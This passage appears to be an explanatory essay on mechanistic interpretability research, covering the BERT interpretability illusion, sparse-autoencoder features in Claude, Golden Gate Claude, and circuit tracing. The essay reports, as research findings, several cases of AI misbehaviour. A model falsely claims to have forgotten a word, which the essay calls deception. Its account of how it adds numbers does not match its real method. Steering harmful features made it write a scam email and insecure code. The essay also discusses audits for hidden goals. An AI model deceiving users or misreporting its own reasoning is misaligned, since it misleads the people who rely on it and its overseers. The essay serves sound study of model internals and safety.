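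Computer-generated drawings were a better test because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Simple curves at the right angle raised the activation as high as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. As a curve rotated, one neuron's activation faded and its neighbour's rose. The drawings also exposed a flaw: barely visible changes in a curve sometimes changed the activation dramatically.

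Finally, the researchers read the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to this one. The positive weights in the grid lie along an arc, so the neuron's activation rises when small pieces of curve appear along a larger curve. Pieces facing the opposite way lower it. In a later article, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to build an artificial curve detector.

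An account good enough to rebuild the mechanism from is much stronger evidence than a picture, and it belongs on the third rung of the ladder. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role nobody understood, so the account is incomplete. The work was also slow: the team expected the ten neurons to take a week, but they took months, and InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons. The team wasn't discouraged, because they thought they had understood the basics at first glance. OpenAI's Microscope website showed, within seconds, a neuron's generated pictures and the photographs that activated it most, and the team considered the two together strong evidence of what a neuron does.

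### What newcomers get today

Newcomers now mostly study language models, and they have a lot more help. Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, updated in September 2025, tells them to spend no more than a month on the basics and then start on projects of one to five days. In an earlier guide to the prerequisites, Nanda and Smith argue that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need, and they recommend 3Blue1Brown's videos for linear algebra. Nanda also explains research on YouTube. The material can still be hard at first. In *Neel Nanda's tutorial*, a set of public notes on working through the guide, a learner reaches an Anthropic paper on language models and calls it "kind of too complicated for me right now".

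ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a more structured option, a bootcamp of four to five weeks. The organisers scheduled its ninth round for 5 October to 6 November 2026. Former participants have gone on to work at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone can also do the course alone, because its creator, Callum McDougall, publishes the exercises and solutions, as a developer notes in Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). The syllabus has changed with the field, and *New ARENA material* lists exercises on probes and on the "psychology" of language models. Probes are an old and simple tool, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them because they work.

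People who only want to look around can use Neuronpedia, a free website that does for language models roughly what Microscope did for image classifiers. Visitors look up a feature and see the passages of text that activate it most, often with a short label written by another AI model.

The same examples recur throughout this material. One is how edges build up into textures, patterns and parts of objects, which *Learned Features*, a chapter in an online textbook, illustrates with the Distill pictures. Another is the tiny network trained on a single task. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, solvers work out how a small network finds the largest number in a list or counts the different symbols in a sequence. A third, from language models, is the induction head, a mechanism that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and predicts "B", the letter that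 followed it.

These are good exercises because a learner can check the answer. In a puzzle, the learner already knows exactly what the network computes and only has to find out how, whereas nobody could write down everything a chatbot computes, even roughly. The examples also leave out most of what a researcher meets in practice, such as neurons that respond to several unrelated things (*Zoom In* describes one that responds to cats and cars) and features that nobody can name. Even the induction head is only part of an explanation, because it doesn't show how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern.

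### One neuron, three meanings

Looking at top examples, as visitors to Neuronpedia do, can be badly misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered this while studying what neurons mean in BERT, a language model from Google (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021).

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so this looked like a neuron for song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about a football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract, and each began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Someone who had seen only one of the three collections would have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

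To see how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons at random and had two annotators look for a pattern in each neuron's ten top sentences. The annotators also examined random sentences and the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. They didn't know which sets were random sentences and which were top sentences.

| What the annotators saw | Sets in which both found a pattern |
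|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 14% |

The patterns were real in that the top sentences resembled one another, but an arbitrary mixture of neurons looked just as meaningful as a single neuron. The patterns also changed with the text. A neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four text collections.

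Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, BERT turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, which works like a position in space, and similar sentences end up close together. Any direction through a collection of sentences therefore leads to an outlying cluster whose sentences have something in common. Second, each collection occupies its own region, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator reported about three times as many patterns per set as another.

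Some things inside BERT may still have a stable meaning. For about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common within a given collection as the neuron's activation rose. This held across all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce. The interpretation of the curve detector also has better support than that of neuron 221, because the team behind it also examined weak activations, drew their own test images and read the weights. But their confidence in a quick glance seems misplaced for language models, where researchers can't change a word slightly as they can a pixel and so depend more on top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text, which takes little effort and would have caught this mistake.

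Intervening in the model is a stronger test, but it can also mislead, and researchers disagree about when. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a similar illusion in experiments that alter activations along a chosen direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even sensible explanations can count as illusions by that paper's definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the experimenters trained and evaluated their method, but also say the examples advanced the field.

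### Whether the cases were too easy

Critics complain that the field has favoured easy cases, and the curve detector is one. Its discoverers picked curves partly because nearly everyone already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is a small step from an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons sit a few layers from the input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the series, describes curve detectors as natural in a vision system and notes that scientists had already found them in animal brains. Researchers also keep returning to them, as in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which repeats the tests with drawn curves on the same network.

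In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues sensed some anxiety among their peers that the work was too qualitative to count as science, and answered that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They also defended the study of small circuits as rigorous. It is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, but a claim about a small circuit can be proved wrong, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights.

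This is a good reason to start with simple cases, and the team went on to less obvious ones. They hadn't expected to find high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, and probably help the network find the edges of objects. But the reply gives no reason to think that the rest of a network will be as tidy. To find out, researchers have to study parts they didn't choose for their clarity. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked their neurons at random, and their results were much less tidy.

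### The quarrel over "mechanistic"

Another complaint is that the usual story starts too late. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. The distinction made sense in 2020, when interpretability mostly meant heat maps of photographs. But researchers working on language had been studying the insides of their models since at least 2016, using probes, analyses of single neurons and experiments that changed activations. They had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

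In 2021 the circuits researchers also turned to language models, and many newcomers joined them out of concern about the dangers of AI. They published mainly on blogs and forums, which many language researchers didn't read. When they began to submit papers to academic conferences, the language researchers were annoyed to find their own methods presented as new. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper ignored about five years of work, including better baselines.

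Overlooking earlier work affects more than who gets credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that language researchers learned to run controls after some early probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. They also note that popular guides often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who starts there could easily miss that lesson and have to learn it again.

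According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, the newer group argued that its detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older tradition, agree that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies because it explained how pairs of components work together. They also credit the newer group with making interpretability popular.

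By 2024, the word "mechanistic" had four meanings, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's count. In the strictest sense, mechanistic work finds causes inside the model, which is close to the definition Barez and colleagues use. More loosely, the word covers any study of a model's internals. It can also mean whatever one particular community produces, or simply all interpretability research. Many language researchers have adopted the label themselves, which Saphra and Wiegreffe bluntly attribute to students needing advisors, funders needing people to fund, and free pizza. A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title therefore has to check whether the researchers changed anything inside the model or only observed it.

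## Golden Gate Claude and the search for concepts inside a model

Single neurons are even harder to interpret in a chatbot than in an image classifier. TIME gave Anthropic's example of a neuron that might respond to semicolons in computer code, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported a way around this problem in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models, using a sparse autoencoder to list a very large number of the model's features. A few days later, they let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and it kept mentioning the bridge.

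### How the list was made

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe running large amounts of text through Claude and recording its activations halfway through the model. They read them from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its results. Each token produces one long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature is present:

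fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

This is the same arithmetic as for an ordinary neuron, with eᵢ as the weights and cᵢ as the constant. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, a list as long as x, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following cost as small as possible, on average:

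‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ, which the researchers set to 5. Suppose one solution rebuilds x perfectly with ten features of strength 1 (and directions of length 1), while another uses two such features and leaves an error of 20. The first solution's total is 0 + 5 × 10 = 50 and the second's is 20 + 5 × 2 = 30, so training pushes the model toward the second.

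The formula does not measure whether a description is meaningful. The researchers hoped that a compact description would also be meaningful, and they admit that the formula is only a stand-in for what they wanted.

The researchers trained three autoencoders and chose in advance how many features each would have. Many of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

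| Features sought | Dead after training | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activations, leaving up to a third unexplained. A similar experiment that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 the following month suggests that this kind of gap matters. When OpenAI replaced the model's real activations with ones rebuilt from features, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

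### How a feature got its name

Each feature in an autoencoder starts with only a number, such as 34M/31164353 for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. To name a feature, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most, with help from labels that Claude models wrote automatically.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead, as they did with BERT, so Templeton and colleagues also checked weaker activations. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). Strong activations fitted their labels very well. Weaker ones fitted less well, and the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these four features because they were easy to interpret.

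The researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used that explanation to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. This is a fairer test, though the BERT study suggests that neurons are not a demanding standard.

The most convincing label in the paper is "code error", because the researchers tried to prove it wrong. The feature activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in Python code. It also activated on the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It didn't activate on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which suggested it wasn't a feature for typos in general, and it did activate on code that divided by zero. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value, Claude invented an error message for code that worked. When they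 forced it far below zero, Claude predicted the output of broken code as though the bug weren't there. The researchers added that other features probably represent other kinds of error.

The grading measured only specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity, or whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, was much harder to measure. To check the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the researchers tried the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was the most active feature each time. They left the sensitivity of features in general for later work.

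### Turning up the bridge

To steer Claude, the researchers held a feature at a value of their choice while the model ran. This amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

x → x + (v − fᵢ) × dᵢ

where v is the chosen value. For the bridge they set v to ten times the highest activation they had seen in ordinary text. Asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it had none, being an AI model. It now replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

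Anthropic put this version on its website for 24 hours, behind a small bridge logo. When people asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge in the fog. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison recounts asking it for pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

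The company stressed that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, rather than telling the model to play a part or retraining it in the ordinary way. The change was precise in that the researchers pushed along one chosen direction, but it was also very large, at ten times the natural maximum.

Golden Gate Claude is a good example of an intervention, the second rung of the ladder. The researchers had named the feature by looking at where it activated. They then forced it on in conversations where it would have been inactive, and the effect matched the name. This is strong evidence that the feature has something to do with how Claude represents the bridge.

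### What one bridge can't tell anyone

The demonstration couldn't show that the researchers had found all or even most of Claude's concepts, and other experiments in the paper suggest they hadn't. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Rare chemical elements also often lacked a feature, while common ones nearly always had one. The researchers estimated that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a list of roughly a billion live features. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short", and that finding every feature with their current method would take far more computing power than training Claude had.

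It also did not show that "Golden Gate Bridge" was exactly the right label. When Claude reads "The Golden Gate Bridge", the word "Bridge" activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature along with one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Claude's concept of the bridge, if it has a single one, could involve all of them. How concepts are divided into features also depends on how many features the autoencoder has. The smallest autoencoder has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, so it makes little sense to ask which of these is the real number of San Francisco concepts in Claude.

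The difference between a feature's label and what activates it matters more when the label is alarming. One feature is labelled "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Its top examples include a company that changes its terms after an acquisition, a website that adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who might break a promise. The label "betrayal" would fit these examples about as well. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

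The claim that researchers could now switch off harmful behaviour matters most for safety, but it had the least support. Most of the safety experiments strengthened harmful features rather than suppressing them. Strengthening a feature for scam emails made Claude write one it would normally have refused to write, and strengthening a feature for insecure code made it write a program with a security flaw. When researchers set a feature for hatred to twenty times its observed maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, which they found unnerving.

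The researchers came closest to correcting deception with a single prompt, in which someone tells Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, but it normally claims that it has. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum value, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. The result is intriguing, but one prompt can't show that the method would work on deception in general.

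Turning a feature down may also fail to remove a concept because other features can carry the same information. The researchers point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. The model could therefore still represent the city even if its New York City feature were set to zero.

Even someone watching the most active features can miss ones that affect the answer. For a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the researchers ranked features by how much the answer changed when they switched each one off. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the top five by this measure, but it was only the 70th most active. The researchers call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", since other prompts gave less tidy results. They also say the work doesn't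 show that any of the features are useful for safety.

### From the paper to the newspaper

Anthropic announced the result in a post called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which much of the press worked from. The post is more careful than its title. It warns that having a feature for sycophantic praise doesn't mean Claude will flatter people, only that it could, and its last paragraphs give several of the main limits. But a reader who stopped after the opening would have read that the company had "identified how millions of concepts are represented" inside Claude, and that this was the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial model.

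Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) was one of the better news reports. The table compares it with the paper, the post and the page that introduced the bridge demonstration.

| Caveat | Paper | Company post | Demonstration page | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features are a small part of the total | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding the rest could cost more than training the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
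| Features alone don't explain how the model uses them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody has yet shown that they improve safety | Yes | Yes | Only as a hope | Only as a hope |
| About 65% of the longest list was dead | Yes | No | No | No |
| About 40% of London boroughs had no feature | Yes | No | No | No |
| There is no agreed way to check whether the features are right | Yes | No | No | No |

The caveats that were repeated longest were about cost and scale. They are easy to explain and a little flattering, because they suggest that the method works and only needs a bigger budget. Anthropic dropped the more awkward caveats before any journalist was involved. The most serious of these is that there is no standard for judging whether the features are correct. In its post, Anthropic told readers that the steering results made the features "likely to be a faithful part" of how Claude represents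 the world. In the abstract of the version posted in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues write that they "lack rigorous methods" for evaluating whether the features are faithful.

The wording also changed in smaller ways. Roose (2024) wrote in the New York Times report, *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, that one feature was active "whenever" Claude was asked to talk about San Francisco. That is a claim about sensitivity, which the researchers had been unable to measure properly. He also gave the number of features as roughly 10 million, a reasonable rounding of the 12 million live ones. GZERO Media then attributed the 10 million to the company's post, which gives only "millions", and wrote of hope that AI companies would "soon have much more control". VentureBeat told readers that the work was early and limited, but contrasted the millions of features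 found with "billions" in the largest models, although the researchers had said they had no estimate of the total.

Even reprinting an article could remove important details. The Deccan Herald's copy of Roose's report said that other researchers had found similar things in "small- and medium-size" models, and that Anthropic was among the first to try the techniques on "a full-size model". Another newspaper's copy omitted both phrases. It said that others had found similar phenomena "in these language models" but that Anthropic was among the first to apply the techniques, which barely makes sense without the distinction in size.

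Anthropic itself made the largest claim, in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet for business customers. The sheet retells the bridge story and suggests to banks and other regulated firms that such techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a specific output. It does call the research early. But an audit trail would have to follow a decision from input to output, while *Scaling Monosemanticity* mostly concerns a list of features at one point in the middle of the model.

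### Tests on practical tasks

Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison to see whether the features were better than simpler tools. They built alternative directions from the same few examples they had used to find each feature, and most of these failed to steer Claude as intended. The researchers cautioned that the alternatives might do better with more examples, and later tests supported this. Outside researchers ran those tests on smaller models whose weights are public, because they don't have access to Claude's.

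In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training examples. A plain probe on the raw activations was almost perfect. A classifier that used only one autoencoder feature was much worse and couldn't even fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it handled familiar kinds of prompt but still did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations, which Anthropic's training data had not included, closed about half the gap.

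A probe trained on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals also did worse, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information that mattered for the task. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests methods of detection and steering on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models. For detection, they measured how often a method rates a text that contains the concept higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. One of the simplest methods, which takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scored about 0.94. The autoencoder feature with the matching label scored about 0.70.

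Bad labels explain much of that shortfall. When the researchers ignored the labels and used examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the score rose to about 0.92. But steering with the features remained poor. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 2 for whether they involved the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Steering with autoencoder features averaged less than 0.2, while asking the model to bring up the concept averaged about 0.9.

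This result makes the bridge demonstration somewhat less impressive, since anyone who just wants a chatbot that talks about a bridge can ask for one. But Anthropic was testing an interpretation of the feature, which it couldn't have done with a prompt.

### Whether the features are really there

Other researchers tested whether training an autoencoder twice would produce the same list of features. Training starts from random numbers, which are determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the seed. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both lists. If the list were an inventory of the model's concepts, far more of it should stay the same when the seed changes.

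Changing the size of the list raises a similar problem. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found, and a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that autoencoders don't find basic units. A researcher can get one feature for Einstein or three, depending on which autoencoder they train.

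In a test like the weight-scrambling check on heat maps, Heap and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features received automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. Evidently, some patterns in the text itself persist through a random network, and the autoencoder picks them up as features.

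There is still good evidence that the bridge feature is real. When researchers turned it up, Claude wrote about the bridge at length, which a random network can't do, whatever anyone does to it. But for the millions of features that nobody has steered, a sensible label and a good automatic score are weak evidence that the model uses them.

### Looking for what nobody thought of

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics have mostly tested them on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but point out that in each case the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, such as harmful requests, and could collect examples of it. A probe or a prompt will usually do better when such examples are available, but an autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts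 without them.

Templeton and colleagues had made the same point in 2024. When they studied the prompt about forgetting a word, they found a feature for inner conflict, which they wouldn't have thought to build a probe for.

Some of the poor steering results may also have come from choosing the wrong features. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that change the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering became two to three times as effective and could compete with methods trained on labelled examples. This supports using autoencoders as tools but not trusting feature labels, because a label based on what activates a feature may be a poor description of what the feature does.

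The reply seems right that a search for unknown concepts doesn't need a complete or unique list of features. A second seed might even help by turning up different ones. But someone has to check each interesting feature afterwards, as the researchers did with the misspelt variable, and nobody can do that by hand for 12 million features. This kind of search also can't support a claim that something is absent. If an auditor finds no feature for a hidden goal, the model might still have that goal, just as it knew London boroughs that were missing from the list of features.

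Researchers were still using and improving the method in 2026. Barez and colleagues cover many newer variants in their survey, some of which try to capture what a layer computes and not just what its activations contain. They list known failures of sparse autoencoders, including dead features, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random seed. The first danger of mechanistic interpretability they discuss is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

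## The publication of "Tracing the thoughts of a large language model"

Anthropic's 2024 list of features covered one point in the middle of Claude, so it couldn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 the company published two technical papers on a way to follow some of the steps in between, using its lightweight commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's post introducing the papers to the public, described an "AI microscope" and gave examples of "AI biology". In one example, Claude adds 36 and 59 by a method quite unlike the one it says it uses. In another, it can choose a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with that word.

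### A stand-in that people can read

Claude processes text in layers, each with two main parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, and a set of neurons processes each token separately. Those neurons are often polysemantic, so a diagram of which neuron affects which would be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a more readable substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder.

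It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it takes what goes into a bank of neurons and tries to produce what comes out, so it imitates a step of the computation. If xₖ is the list of activations going into layer k, the transcoder's features at that layer are

aₖ = J(Eₖxₖ)

where Eₖ is a table of weights and J sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of layer n's output then adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

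ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

Each D is another table of weights. Training works much as it does for an autoencoder, with the neurons' real output as the target. Letting a feature write to many layers means researchers don't have to trace a long chain of near-identical features, but it may also make the stand-in skip steps that Claude takes.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised error was 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of what the neurons did.

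The researchers replaced the neurons with the transcoder to make a replacement model that could predict text by itself. They tested one built for a smaller, 18-layer model, and it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. They had left out tokens that the original predicted easily, so the score on ordinary text would probably be higher.

But explaining a particular answer requires a stand-in that gives that answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore measured the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's at every point and added it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original's attention patterns. The patched version gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the two work in the same way, because the researchers put the difference back in.

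### From one prompt to a diagram

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduce the next step with a simple prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude completes with "Austin". A computer draws a graph with a node for every token, active feature, error and likely output. The arrow from one feature, s, to another, t, has the strength

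A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

which is the activation of s multiplied by the weight that connects them. With attention held fixed, the arrows arriving at a feature simply add up. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a Texas feature, and everything else contributes −0.5. The Texas feature then receives 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

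Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital" to make a diagram with a few boxes. In this example, Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin.

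The diagram describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the "say a capital" group, as expected from the diagram. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

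These are good tests because the prediction came first and the result could have contradicted it. They are also rather lenient, because Ameisen and colleagues, by their own account, usually changed whole groups of features, tried the change over different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. In a broader check, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after a change but much less accurate many layers later.

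The public version of the Dallas result is also oversimplified. Anthropic told readers that Claude combines two facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", but the graph contains both the two-step route and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At the equals sign in "36+59=", Claude's features form several paths that work in parallel. One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like one entry in an addition table, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

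The addition-table features look like an unnecessary detour, but a network of this kind can't do without some such step. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, and a weighted sum treats the two numbers separately, as g(x) + h(y). Suppose one feature had to recognise every pair that adds up to 5. Its sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to be large. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

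so the sum for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4 must be large too, and the feature would wrongly respond to a 4 or a 6. The network has to combine the digits in an intermediate step first.

Addition is also an unusually good subject because researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They admit that they made many mistakes when they had only passages of ordinary text, such as labelling the feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't check every case for most features in Claude, and they wonder how much worse their labels must be for something like the subtle variations of refusal.

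The interventions mostly went as expected. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91. The paths are largely separate, but nobody can yet predict exactly what Claude will do when one fails.

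The most persuasive evidence comes from outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6 + 9 feature was also active in a citation of the journal Polymer, just before the year. Someone who had only guessed that Claude adds in this way would have been unlikely to look there. The citation was to volume 36, and the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998.

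Specialists already knew of the basic strategy. Ameisen and colleagues credit Nikankin and colleagues with describing addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. Claude's own account of its method drew wider public attention. Asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced this longer conversation too, and found that the answer came from the same features as before.

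Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do them in some other way. The post says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategy, but the experiment shows only that Claude's explanation differs from the mechanism it used.

### A rhyme before the line

The poetry prompt gives Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could do this by improvising until the last word and then picking one that rhymes and makes sense. According to the post, the researchers expected this and had set out to show that Claude didn't plan ahead.

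The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it". There, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Making the same changes at any other token had no effect on the last word.

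These features anticipate how the line will end and also influence the words before the ending. The "rabbit" features make "like" more likely, since "like" sets up a comparison that can end in "rabbit", and suppressing them changes those earlier words as well as the ending. "Planning" seems a fair word for this, if it means only that a word Claude hasn't written yet affects the ones it writes first.

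The researchers then planted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In a verse about a bot named Claude, it wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". This shows that Claude can usually build a line around a planted word. It is less clear how often Claude picks such a word by itself, because Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned at all. The post doesn't mention this and says simply that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead".

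### What the graphs missed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers call the examples "existence proofs", meaning that each shows a mechanism operating in a certain context but doesn't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

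The method's biggest gap is in explaining attention. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but misses the induction head, which finds that "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The researchers accept that the new method could count as a step backwards here, since older methods had explained this behaviour. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but couldn't show how Claude identified that option as correct.

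In other cases, the transcoder itself fails. When a request for malicious software had scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Claude refused the request, but the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the danger. This is especially important to know when checking a model's safety, because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

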